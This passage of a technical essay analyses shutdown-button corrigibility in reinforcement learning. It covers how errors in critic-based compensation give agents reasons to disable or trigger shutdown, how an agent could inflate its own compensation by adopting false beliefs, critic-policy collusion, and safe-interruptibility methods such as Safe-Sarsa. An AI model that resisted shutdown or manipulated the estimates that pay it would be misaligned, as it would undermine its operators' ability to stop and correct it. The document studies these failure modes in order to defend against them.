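Choosing the most overpaid route also makes the error more likely to fall outside the band. A single route is overpaid by more than 2 about 2.3% of the time, but the largest of ten errors is above 2 about 21% of the time. When the overpayment is above this limit, the robot also has a reason to press the button. At $p=0.01$, where the limit is 1.01, the probabilities are about 16% for a single route and 82% for the largest of ten errors.

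Q-learning has a bias of the same kind. Its update uses the highest of several estimated action-values, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Random errors that average zero therefore produce training targets that are too high on average. Experience can correct some of this bias, because an agent that tries an overvalued action receives less reward than expected and lowers its estimate.

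Experience does not correct excessive compensation for shutdown in the same way. The trainer credits the robot with 11.54, so a robot that takes the overcompensated route and is interrupted there receives the full reward it expected, and further training reinforces that choice.

This problem does not arise for the critics in current language-model training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to make updates less noisy, and found none that train the policy to maximise the critic's estimates. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that a baseline from a badly trained critic still leaves the average policy update unbiased, though it may be noisier. Compensation, however, is given only in interrupted runs. If the model's actions affect whether an interruption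 happens, an error in the compensation favours some actions over others, and training will reinforce those actions. A critic can therefore be good enough as a baseline but a poor source of compensation. This is true even when the errors are accidental and the agent cannot change the estimate itself.

### The continuation that nobody observes

Because a shutdown ends the run, nobody finds out what the agent would have earned by continuing. The critic has to extrapolate from runs in which nobody pressed the button.

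This can work if the operators press at random. At the robot's bench, half of the runs continue and each of those earns 10, so the trainer can drop the interrupted runs from the critic's training data and still get the right estimate. If the trainer instead keeps them and uses the critic's own estimate as their reward, the estimate still converges to 10 but can take much longer. Each round of training multiplies the remaining error by $p$, so at $p=0.99$ the error takes about 69 rounds to halve.

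Operators usually stop a run because they have noticed something, so the runs they stop differ from the runs they allow to finish. Suppose some robots have a fault that the operators can see but the critic cannot detect. A faulty robot would get a reward of only 4 by continuing, but the operators always stop it. The only completed runs in the critic's training data come from healthy robots, so it estimates 10, and the trainer gives every faulty robot 6 too much compensation.

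The opposite error, compensation that is too low, is worse for safety. Suppose the robot finds a shortcut that earns 30 in a way the operators would never allow, and they stop every robot that starts on it. No run with the shortcut finishes, so the critic's estimate remains at 10 and the compensation is 20 too low. The robot has a reason to give up as much as 20 in reward to avoid a button press that it knows is coming. This is also the kind of case people want a shutdown button for, because the agent is earning a high reward by doing something they object to.

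Giving the critic more information can help with the faulty robots if some of them are allowed to continue, but it can't help with the shortcut if the operators stop every run that takes it, because the critic then has no finished run to learn from.

Language models allow a more direct solution when the task consists only of writing text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use the fact that the state of such a task is just the text so far. A trainer can give the partial text back to the model, let it write several independent continuations, and average their rewards:

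$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}R_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of continuations and $R_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th. The average is an unbiased estimate of the continuation value, and it doesn't need a critic. With 128 continuations from a point where the model succeeds half the time, its standard error is about 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a task worth 10, that is 0.44, which usually keeps the error within the robot's safe range of −1 to 1.

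The method works only if the trainer can reset the environment to the moment of interruption. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that this is rare in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the standard software resets only to the start. An agent that has sent emails or moved real objects cannot return to an earlier state by rereading its own text. Letting it continue in order to see what it would have earned would also defeat the purpose of the shutdown. The trainer would need to simulate everything the agent can affect, and the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation.

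### How accurate learned critics are

The usual way to check a critic is to compare its estimates with the returns agents later collect. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this for agents that control simulated bodies. On Walker2d, a task where a two-legged figure has to walk, the value network predicted its training targets well, even on data it had not seen, but its estimates were off from the true value function by about 50%.

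One reason may be that each training target combines the critic's previous estimate with a correction, so a network can match its targets closely without matching the returns. A 50% error on the robot's task would be 5, far outside the band at $p=0.5$. The critic was still useful as a baseline, since agents that trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found similar weaknesses in language models trained on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method with a critic. The critic's estimates were biased, and it was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in a solution.

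More recent work has measured the size of these errors. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 partial solutions to about 1,000 mathematics problems, written by the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They estimated each partial solution's true chance of success from 20 continuations, then trained a PPO critic while keeping the policy fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's average error was 0.161 or 0.169 on problems it had not seen, and 0.152 or 0.158 on problems it had trained on, depending on a training setting.

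A much simpler estimate did about as well. For each problem, Chen and colleagues took the average score of the model's complete answers and used it as the estimate at every point in every solution. Its average error was 0.164. On science questions its error was 0.215, while the critic's was 0.220 on unseen questions and 0.198 on questions it had trained on. They conclude that the critic's estimates collapse towards the group average. Compensation from such a critic would be little better than a fixed reward for each problem, and would have the defects of any fixed shutdown reward.

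For a task worth 10, an average error of 0.16 becomes 1.6. Some of this error comes from the 20 continuations used as a reference, since chance alone could account for an average error of up to about 0.09. If we allow for this and assume normally distributed errors, the error would fall outside the robot's band of −2 to 2 in roughly a quarter to a third of states. In a similar share, the compensation would be too high by more than 1.01, the limit when the probability of a press is 0.01. These estimates come from uninterrupted solutions, so they don't include the additional difficulty of runs that operators always stop.

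A critic's average error is weak evidence of whether its estimate changes when the true value does. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model trained on mathematics. For 64 answers, the researchers sampled between 128 and 256 continuations from each of 19 intermediate points. The model's chance of success often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimate stayed comparatively flat, which they call *value flattening*.

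They attribute it partly to the training data. When the only reward comes at the end, every point in an answer has the same training target: 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. If the estimates within one answer have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the final reward is $R$, the critic's average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error}=(m-R)^2+s^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation in the estimates within one answer. With unlimited data, the true values would still give the lowest average error, because different continuations from the same point end differently. With the data available in practice, the penalty pushes the estimates towards a flat line. Li and colleagues identify a second cause of flattening, which is that neighbouring points share nearly all their text and so produce similar updates. They also found flattening in FrozenLake,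 a simple game in which an agent crosses an icy grid with holes. The estimates became smoother and less accurate as they enlarged the grid without changing the training setup.

A flat critic gives the agent too much compensation when its run is going badly and too little when it is going well. This brings back a problem that reading the value at the moment of interruption was meant to solve. In the earlier example, a coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. A flat critic still estimates 5 after the coin has landed, so a press on tails gives the agent 5 instead of 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, compared with 5 for watching the coin. The agent also has a reason to disable the button on heads, where a press would give it 5 instead of 10.

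*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest check of this kind. It tested critics for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base at five stages of training, using 128 continuations from each of nine points per answer, or about 5.9 million in total. The test measured only whether the critic's estimate moved in the right direction between one point and the next. The ordinary PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, which is no better than chance.

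In one answer, the model falsely claimed that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. An agent interrupted at that point would have received compensation for a success that its own error had made very unlikely.

Counting correct directions is a harsh test because many changes are small and their direction is hard to measure, even with 128 continuations. But in a separate comparison with a fixed policy, leaving out the less certain changes raised the ordinary critic's accuracy only from 50.51% to 51.19%.

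Wang and colleagues also redesigned the critic. If the reward is either 1 or 0, the value of a partial answer is its probability of success. By Bayes' rule, each new token (a word or piece of a word) changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{token}\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{token}\mid\text{failure})}.$$

Their critic therefore outputs a change at each token and adds the changes up, instead of estimating each value separately. With a fixed policy, this measurably improved how often the critic got the direction of change right, but only to 52.71%, or 53.94% when the less certain changes were excluded. Li and colleagues instead trained their critic on only a few widely spaced points in each answer. This reduced its squared error, measured relative to each answer's average, by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points in the answer. In both cases, the policies trained with the better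 critic also solved more problems.

Critics seem to have more trouble with longer tasks that have many separate steps. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. Training with an ordinary critic worked less well than training with the average score of a group of attempts. Showing the critic the solved grid, which the model could not see, produced the largest improvement among their tasks. *ProAct* (2026), which trains language-model agents to act in interactive environments, reports that critics' estimates have high variance on long tasks and often make training unstable. It replaces the critic with estimates from sampled runs.

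A trainer could also use the solved grid for compensation, because only the trainer sees the critic's output. Given the information available to the model, the compensation would still be right on average if the operators' decision to press did not depend on the solution. If it did, having the solution would help the critic account for the facts that led them to press. But this method requires tasks whose answers are already known, which excludes much of what people would want a capable agent to do.

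### Shifting the errors or widening the band

If the errors are too large for the band, a designer can try to move them, reduce them, or make interference more expensive.

Adding a *fixed bonus* to the compensation raises every error by the same amount. Fewer errors then fall below the band, where the agent has reason to prevent a press, but more can rise above it, where the agent has reason to cause one. If errors range from −3 to 3 and the band from −2 to 2, a bonus of 1 removes every incentive to prevent a press but raises the largest error from 3 to 4. A large enough bonus makes even working robots shut down, as in Carey's game.

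No bonus can fix this case, because the errors cover a range of 6 and the band is 4 wide. Shifting helps only if the range of errors is narrower than the band, whose width is $c/p+k/(1-p)$. If the agent can interfere at any moment, the usable width is only $c+k$, which is 2 for the robot.

*Deliberate underpayment* shifts the errors in the other direction, which helps keep them below the band's upper limit. It looks attractive when presses are rare, because the band then extends far below zero. At $p=0.01$, subtracting 2 from errors between −3 and 3 puts all of them between −5 and 1, within the band. But once the robot sees the operator reaching for the button, any underpayment greater than 1 gives it a reason to resist.

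With critics as inaccurate as those of Ilyas and colleagues, the margin would have to be very large. Suppose the estimate for the robot's task could be 50% too high or too low, so it lies between 5 and 15. To be sure of never overcompensating, the trainer can use only two thirds of the estimate. The compensation then lies between 3.33 and 10, and the error can be as low as −6.67. In this worst case, the robot leaves the button alone only if the probability of a press is at most 15%, so the critic with its safety margin is little better than no compensation, for which the limit is 10%.

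How the designer undercompensates the agent also matters when the agent switches to a new task instead of shutting down. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, a negative $\epsilon$ undercompensates the agent by a share of the new reward it expects, if that reward is positive. They prove that, among policies that are equally good for the old reward, the agent then prefers one that earns less of the new reward, so it has a reason to do worse at the new task. Subtracting a fixed amount instead avoids this particular incentive.

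An *ensemble* is a set of critics trained separately, for example from different random starting points. Averaging them reduces errors on both sides of the band, as long as the errors are independent. In the example with ten routes, averaging ten critics reduces the excess on the best-looking route from 0.77 to about 0.24. A more cautious designer can use the lowest estimate. Chen and colleagues mention that a version of this is used in TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2018 that trains two critics and uses the smaller estimate. With two independent critics, taking the smaller estimate reduces the excess to about 0.34, compared with about 0.54 for averaging.

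Taking the lowest estimate is another way of deliberately undercompensating the agent, so it makes overcompensation less likely but undercompensation more likely. The shortfall is greatest where the critics disagree most, which is likely to be in unfamiliar situations, and these are often when operators want to press the button. Ensembles also need more computing power, and a critic for a language model is typically as large as the model itself.

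*Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) describes a way to improve the fit that takes less computation. Ordinary training can leave a value network stuck at a poor approximation, so the method makes slightly altered copies of the network and searches them for a better one.

Neither method helps with errors that all the critics share. If no run with the forbidden shortcut finishes, every critic will underestimate the shortcut's value, and their estimates may be close to each other. Flattening is also likely to affect all the critics, because they train on the same targets. Removing a shared error requires different data or a design in which the errors cancel.

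*Making interference less attractive* means raising $c$ and $k$, which protects against both disabling the robot's button and causing a press. Raising both from 1 to 3 widens the band at $p=0.5$ from ±2 to ±6, enough for the 50% errors. A designer might put the button out of the robot's reach or require several people to agree to a shutdown, though requiring agreement would slow a real shutdown as well as making a false alarm harder to produce. Penalties in the reward do less, because the width of the band depends on the method of interference that loses the agent the least, and the penalties may not cover that method.

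This remedy must also handle cases where the robot gains by avoiding the button. The detour worth 10.1 has a cost of −0.1, so at $p=0.5$ the lower limit of the band is 0.2 instead of −2. Even perfect compensation is then too low, which is why Carey calls the result brittle. A solution is possible when causing a press has a cost, because the robot at the bench won't press the button itself unless the overpayment exceeds 2. The trainer can therefore aim for an overpayment of 1.1, halfway between the limits, and the robot will neither take the detour nor cause a press as long as the critic's estimate is within 0.9 of the true value.

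## When the agent can change the estimate that pays it

An accidental error in the compensation gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press. If the agent can influence the estimate that sets the compensation, it also has a reason to create an error. It gains by raising the estimate above what it would really get by continuing, and then being interrupted.

Much of the theory assumes that the agent can't change the estimate that sets its compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a true world model, which leaves the agent no false beliefs to adopt. Armstrong's *Indifference* covers several agents and several changes of reward, but all the agents use the same probability function. His *Double Corrigibility* addresses the problem directly. An agent that knows its utility function is about to change gains by adopting beliefs under which its expected utility is high for the old function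 and low for the new one.

### Swapping a fair coin for a certain one

Armstrong illustrates this with a coin. The agent starts with a utility $u$, which is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Its developers are going to replace $u$ with $v$, which is 1 on tails and 0 on heads, and then toss the coin. The agent believes the coin is fair, but before the replacement it can make itself certain that the coin will land heads.

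At the replacement, the developers pay the usual compensation, calculated with whatever beliefs the agent holds by then:

$$C=\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\text{ kept}]-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\text{ replaced}].$$

If the agent keeps its belief that the coin is fair, $C$ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If it swaps that belief for certainty of heads, $C$ is 1 − 0 = 1. The agent chooses while it still believes the coin is fair, so it expects 0.5 from $v$ either way. Keeping the belief is worth 0.5 in total and swapping it is worth 1.5, so the agent swaps, knowing that the new belief is unfounded.

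False beliefs usually lead to bad decisions, but this doesn't always stop an agent from adopting them. Armstrong tests this by offering the agent a bet on tails after the swap. Suppose the bet costs 1 and returns 3 if the coin lands tails. An agent that believes the coin is fair takes the bet and expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, while an agent certain of heads refuses it. Keeping the fair-coin belief is now worth 1, but swapping is still worth 1.5. With these beliefs on offer, the bet prevents the swap only if its expected gain under the fair-coin belief is more than 1.

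Even a very good bet doesn't prevent smaller distortions. If the bet returned 6 on tails, it would be worth 2, and the agent would not give it up for a compensation of 1. But an agent that put the chance of heads at 80% would still take this bet, expecting to gain 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2. It would also get a compensation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 without making any worse decision. *Double Corrigibility* says more generally that the agent will not ruin beliefs it needs later, but it can distort them slightly.

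### A correction for changes of belief

The incentive arises because the agent chooses with its present beliefs while its later beliefs set the payment. Armstrong's remedy, *double indifference*, adds another reward at the moment the agent changes its beliefs:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[C_{\text{now}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[C_{\text{new}}].$$

Here $C_{\text{new}}$ is the compensation that the new beliefs will produce. $C_{\text{now}}$ is the compensation that the present beliefs would produce in the same situation, taking into account the decisions the agent will make under the new beliefs. Adding $D$ therefore replaces $C_{\text{new}}$, which the agent could have inflated, with $C_{\text{now}}$, which it considers accurate.

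For the swap to certain heads, $D$ is 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the gain. The correction should also leave the agent free to improve its beliefs. To test this, suppose the agent can adopt a forecaster that makes fully confident predictions of how the coin will land. The forecaster is always right when the coin lands tails, but wrong half the time when it lands heads. Although it predicts tails too often, it raises the value of the original bet from 0.5 to 0.75 because the agent avoids half of the losing bets.

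| Beliefs adopted | Expected $v$, with the bet | Compensation $C$ | Total without $D$ | Correction $D$ | Total with $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain heads | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Adding $D$ moves the useful forecaster from last to first in the agent's ranking, and certain heads from first to last. The totals in the last column equal $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[u\mid u\text{ kept, new beliefs}]$, so with $D$ the agent judges beliefs by how well they would serve $u$ if nobody replaced $u$.

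*Double Corrigibility* gives an earlier version of the correction, which subtracts the compensation expected after the change of beliefs from the compensation expected without it. This version also removes the gain from being certain of heads. But it makes the agent choose beliefs by how well they serve $v$, even before the developers have switched it to $v$. The two versions give the same results in the table only because the bet is worth the same under both utilities.

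### Why the correction must be recursive

The correction $D$ is a reward, so the agent can try to collect it. Suppose the agent already has the forecaster and can return to the fair-coin belief one step before the choice in the table. It knows that it would then readopt the forecaster and collect a $D$ of 0.5. Its final beliefs, bets and compensation would be the same as if it had done nothing, so it would gain 0.5 just by abandoning good beliefs and readopting them.

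To prevent this, each $D$ must also subtract the $D$ rewards that the agent expects later. Returning to the fair-coin belief then produces a correction of −0.5, which cancels the 0.5 that the agent expects later. The definition is recursive, but each correction depends only on later ones, so a designer can calculate them by starting at the last possible change of belief and working backwards.

An agent that runs indefinitely has no last change. Armstrong found that the corrections stay bounded if the discount factor is below 0.5, but did not settle whether they do at higher values. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its size, so the result covers only very short-sighted agents.

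Ordinary learning doesn't need the correction. An agent about to look at a fair coin expects to become certain of either heads or tails, with equal probability. Its compensation will be 1 or −1, so on average it gains nothing by looking. Armstrong shows that $D$ is zero whenever the agent expects its later beliefs to agree with its present ones on average, so the incentive comes only from changes that the agent expects to bias its beliefs.

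### Planning and drift in trained networks

A trained system could exploit its compensation as Armstrong's agent does only if it could predict how its value estimates will change and what it will receive as a result. The correction for belief changes requires even more, because the agent's estimator has to make sensible predictions about itself and about any estimator that might replace it, as *Double Corrigibility* notes. A critic outputs one number for each state and has no output for what a differently trained critic would estimate.

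Training can inflate the estimate even if the agent doesn't plan to inflate it. When the policy and the critic are two outputs of one network, they share most of its parameters. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, considers this an advantage because the critic has access to the same information and internal activations as the policy, so its estimates can reasonably count as the agent's beliefs. But an update meant to change the policy also changes the shared parameters, and therefore the estimates.

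Normally, later outcomes correct such side effects. They do so only weakly if the trainer trains the critic on interrupted runs credited with its own estimate, since each round then leaves a share $p$ of the existing error, where $p$ is the probability of a press. If each round of policy training then adds $\delta$ to the estimate, the error settles where $e=pe+\delta$, which gives

$$e=\frac{\delta}{1-p}.$$

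A side effect of 0.1 per round becomes a lasting error of 0.2 when the robot's operators interrupt half the runs, and 10 when they interrupt 99%. If they interrupt every run, the error grows without limit.

If the training code treats the compensation as a fixed number, the side effects may lower the estimate as easily as raise it. If the policy update can instead change the parameters that produce the compensation, training will raise the estimate directly, because that increases the reward.

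Double indifference doesn't prevent drift, because it works by changing what a planning agent prefers, and drift involves no choice. To stop drift, the trainer has to separate the estimate from the policy updates or tie it to real outcomes.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a related problem in 2010. An adviser predicts the result of each available action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the best prediction. The decision-maker can check only that action's prediction against its result, so the adviser may do better by misreporting its predictions for the other actions.

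Suppose action A is worth 0 or 20 with equal probability, and action B is always worth 8. An honest adviser predicts 10 for A and 8 for B, so the decision-maker takes A. If the adviser's penalty is the squared error of its prediction for the action taken, the penalty is 100 whether A turns out to be worth 0 or 20. If the adviser instead predicts 7 for A, the decision-maker takes B and the penalty is 0. The decision-maker loses 2 on average, and nobody finds out that the prediction for A was false, because A was never taken.

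Hudson points out that a critic and a policy could also gain by cooperating, if they can commit to it before observing their situation. In his design, the policy's reward is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 12 for B and the policy takes it, the policy receives 12 instead of the 10 it would get for A, and the critic's penalty falls from 100 to 16. Both do better, but the true value of the chosen action falls from 10 to 8.

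An ordinary critic has no direct incentive to do this. Its training moves each estimate towards the observed outcome without accounting for how the estimate affected the choice of action. The incentive appears if training rewards the whole system for accurate predictions, or if the critic can plan.

One remedy is to take every action with some positive probability and divide the adviser's penalty by the probability of the action taken. This increases the penalty for rarely chosen actions enough to offset their rarity, so the adviser's expected penalty no longer depends on which action its predictions favour. Scoring rules that make honest prediction the best strategy in this setting are called *strictly proper decision scoring rules*. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used such rules in simulations where several agents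 learned to pool their information for a decision.

The agent never carries on after its shutdown button is pressed, so operators could test the critic's prediction for carrying on only by letting some runs continue after a press. If they did this once in a hundred presses, each such run would count a hundredfold, making the training very noisy. A robot about to do damage would also sometimes keep going after the button was pressed.

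Hudson solves this by setting two critics, or two copies of one critic, in zero-sum competition. Each critic's score is its rival's penalty minus its own. If both predict honestly, the unavoidable error on A affects them equally, so each scores 0 whether the policy takes A or B. Neither gains by steering the policy towards the more predictable action. A critic also loses by cooperating with the policy. If it predicts 12 for B while its rival predicts 8, it scores −16.

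The competition removes the motive to misreport, but it doesn't supply the missing outcome when every run of some kind ends in shutdown. It also doesn't prevent the estimates from drifting when both critics share parameters with the policy.

### What the defences assume

A trainer can *freeze the critic* by using a separate copy with fixed parameters to calculate all the compensation, so that policy updates cannot change it. This assumes that the continuation value of each state stays roughly what it was when the copy was made. If the robot later learns to earn 20 from the bench, a frozen critic still sets compensation at 10, and the robot has a reason to resist shutdown. Replacing the copy regularly would fix this, but it would also bring in any accumulated drift. Freezing also doesn't protect what the critic observes, so a robot could arrange its parts to make an unfinished task look nearly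 done.

Training the critic only on uninterrupted runs stops it from learning from rewards that its own estimates set. In the drift example, the error stays at about 0.1 per round even when the operators interrupt 99% of runs, as long as there are enough finished runs to learn from. The method assumes that interrupted runs would have gone as well as the others, but the robot can make this false. If it can tell that an interruption is coming, it can save effort by working carelessly, and a critic that cannot detect the carelessness will still credit the robot with the value of careful work.

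Hudson's defence is to give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. If the action changes the agent's beliefs or goal, it does so too late to affect that reward. This requires the agent to ignore all later rewards. Armstrong's agent swaps its beliefs at one step and is rewarded at a later one, so giving the reward early would not stop it if it cared about the later step. Hudson therefore sets the discount factor to 0. The agent still takes the long term into account because each reward is itself a prediction of long-run value.

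Simply moving ordinary compensation earlier would not work, because an estimate read before the press can be out of date when the press happens. Hudson avoids this by giving his agent the prediction at every step, whether or not an update or shutdown follows.

Hudson proves that rewarding the agent early also removes its incentive to tamper with its goal when training has mistakenly taught it to value the reward itself, and he applies the same argument to beliefs. The proof assumes that the world's response to the agent's actions doesn't depend on the agent's goal. He acknowledges that the problem may reappear in the prediction that sets the reward. If the critic has wrongly learned that tampering leads to high value, it will predict high value for a tampering action before the action takes effect, and the agent will be rewarded for choosing it. Hudson expects training to select against such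 errors, because the critic learns from actions taken while the agent has a different goal from the one the critic is evaluating. He also suggests switching the agent between several goals during training, which would give the critic direct evidence of what happens when the agent's goal changes.

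## Keeping interruptions out of the learning update

The methods described so far adjust the agent's reward to compensate for interruptions. This compensation can be wrong, and the agent may be able to influence it. A trainer can instead leave the reward unchanged and change what the agent learns from an interruption, so that it learns the policy it would have learned without interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted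 runs from the training data is not a safe remedy, because it is likely to introduce its own bias.

### Interruptions as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When the operators press the button, the agent's software replaces its normal policy for a while. The training data then look as if the agent had chosen the imposed actions itself. Their *interruption scheme* has three parts:

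- The *initiation function* $I(h)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that determines whether an interruption should start after history $h$, for example because an operator has sent a signal.
- The *interruption policy* $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff.
- The number $\theta_t$, also from 0 to 1, is the probability that the agent obeys at step $t$ when $I$ calls for an interruption.

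An agent with normal policy $\pi$ then chooses its actions according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

If $\theta_t$ is 0.9 and somebody has pressed the button, so that $I(h)=1$, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its normal policy the other 10%.

Orseau and Armstrong let the agent occasionally ignore the shutdown mechanism, which provides the missing data described earlier. They also require $\theta_t$ to rise towards 1, so that the disobedience fades out.

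The probability of ignoring an interruption, $1-\theta_t$, can fall slowly. One schedule proven sufficient is $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$, where $c'$ is a positive constant no greater than 1. With $c'=1$ and natural logarithms, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Long stops are also less reliable than short ones, because the agent decides at random at every step whether to obey. At $\theta=0.99$, a robot ordered to stand still for 100 steps does so throughout with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

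In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues note that such slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which the operators try to interrupt at every step, and that $\theta$ could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster it can rise without losing the guarantee. Even a brief period of partial obedience may be unacceptable where a single ignored press could do serious damage.

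They define safe interruptibility by what the agent would do if interruptions ceased. Take the history $h_t$ that the interrupted agent has produced by time $t$. From there, compare its normal policy $\pi$ with the best possible policy $\pi^*$, with no further interruptions in either case. The normal policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a schedule with $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which

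$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\right]=0.$$

A weaker version requires only that the gap averaged over time goes to zero.

This definition rules out the policy that earns the most while interruptions continue. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can either stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8, or pass through a second state and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2. An interruption in the second state would force it to take an action that earns 0. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, so it earns more by staying put. But if the interruptions ceased, staying put would earn 0.2 less than the second option, and that gap would never shrink.

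A safely interruptible agent may therefore earn less reward than it could. The warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain, and somebody would have to keep carrying it back. It also wouldn't learn from the interruptions that people dislike what it is doing. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent a correct reward function, so it would have to learn this from the reward.

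### Why Q-learning needs no correction and Sarsa does

After each step, Q-learning and Sarsa both move the estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards a target. The *learning rate* $\alpha$ sets how far:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\times\text{target}.$$

The Q-learning target, as given earlier, is $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Sarsa's is $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$, where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent in fact takes in $s'$.

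Suppose the robot walks to its bench, which earns no reward. At the bench, working has a Q-value of 10, and going to the charging dock ends the run and has a Q-value of 0. The operators' interruption policy sends the robot to the dock. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot's current estimate for walking to the bench is 9.

If nobody interrupts, the robot works, so the Q-learning and Sarsa targets are both 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate for walking to the bench stays at 9. If the operators interrupt and send the robot to the dock, the Q-learning target is still 9, because working is still the best action at the bench. The forced trip updates only the estimate for going to the dock, which is correctly 0. But the Sarsa target falls to 0.9 × 0 = 0, which lowers the estimate for walking to the bench to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

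If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A Sarsa robot would then prefer any alternative worth more than 4.5 that keeps it away from the bench, while a Q-learning robot would prefer such an alternative only if it were worth more than 9.

The size of the correction that Sarsa needs follows from the two targets. Let $a_\pi$ be the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen at the bench and $a_{\text{INT}}$ the action that the interruption imposed. A bonus $c$ makes the interrupted update match the uninterrupted one if

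$$r+c+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{INT}})=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_\pi),$$

which gives

$$c=\gamma\left[Q(s',a_\pi)-Q(s',a_{\text{INT}})\right].$$

For the robot, $c$ is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9. The update multiplies this by the learning rate of 0.1, so the bonus raises the new estimate by 0.9, from 8.1 back to 9. For Q-learning, the same calculation gives a bonus of zero because both sides contain the same maximum. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward vanishes for Q-learners when only the policy changes.

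Orseau and Armstrong make the correction without giving the agent a bonus. In their modified algorithm, *Safe-Sarsa*, the agent draws an action from its own policy at $s'$ and uses that action's Q-value in the target, even if the interruption made it do something else. The difference from ordinary Sarsa is exactly the $c$ above. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) summarises the approach as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected, which shows its similarity to compensation.

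Like compensation, Safe-Sarsa relies on the agent's own estimates, but errors in those estimates are easier to correct. If the robot values working at 13 when the true value is 10, the target for walking to the bench is too high, at 11.7. The robot still works at the bench whenever nobody interrupts it or it ignores an interruption, and each time, its estimate moves towards 10. With compensation, the trainer gave the robot the excess as real reward, so its experience matched the overestimate.

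The convergence proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair and tries every pair an unlimited number of times. Neural networks share parameters between states, and agents that use them visit only a few states, so the proofs don't apply to them directly.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that no computer could run. The agent goes through a fixed list of models, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. It can eventually do well in any deterministic world that a program could simulate. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They say it is unclear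 whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible.

### Runs that end and runs that are cut off

Engineers already use a similar correction for time limits in ordinary training. They usually stop a training run after a fixed number of steps and start another, so that the agent sees a wider range of situations. A simulated walker that is still upright when it is stopped at step 1,000 could have kept earning reward. But if the learning code treats the time limit as the end of the task, it records the future reward from that point as zero.

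Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the code should distinguish the two cases. When a step with reward $r$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate, the target should be

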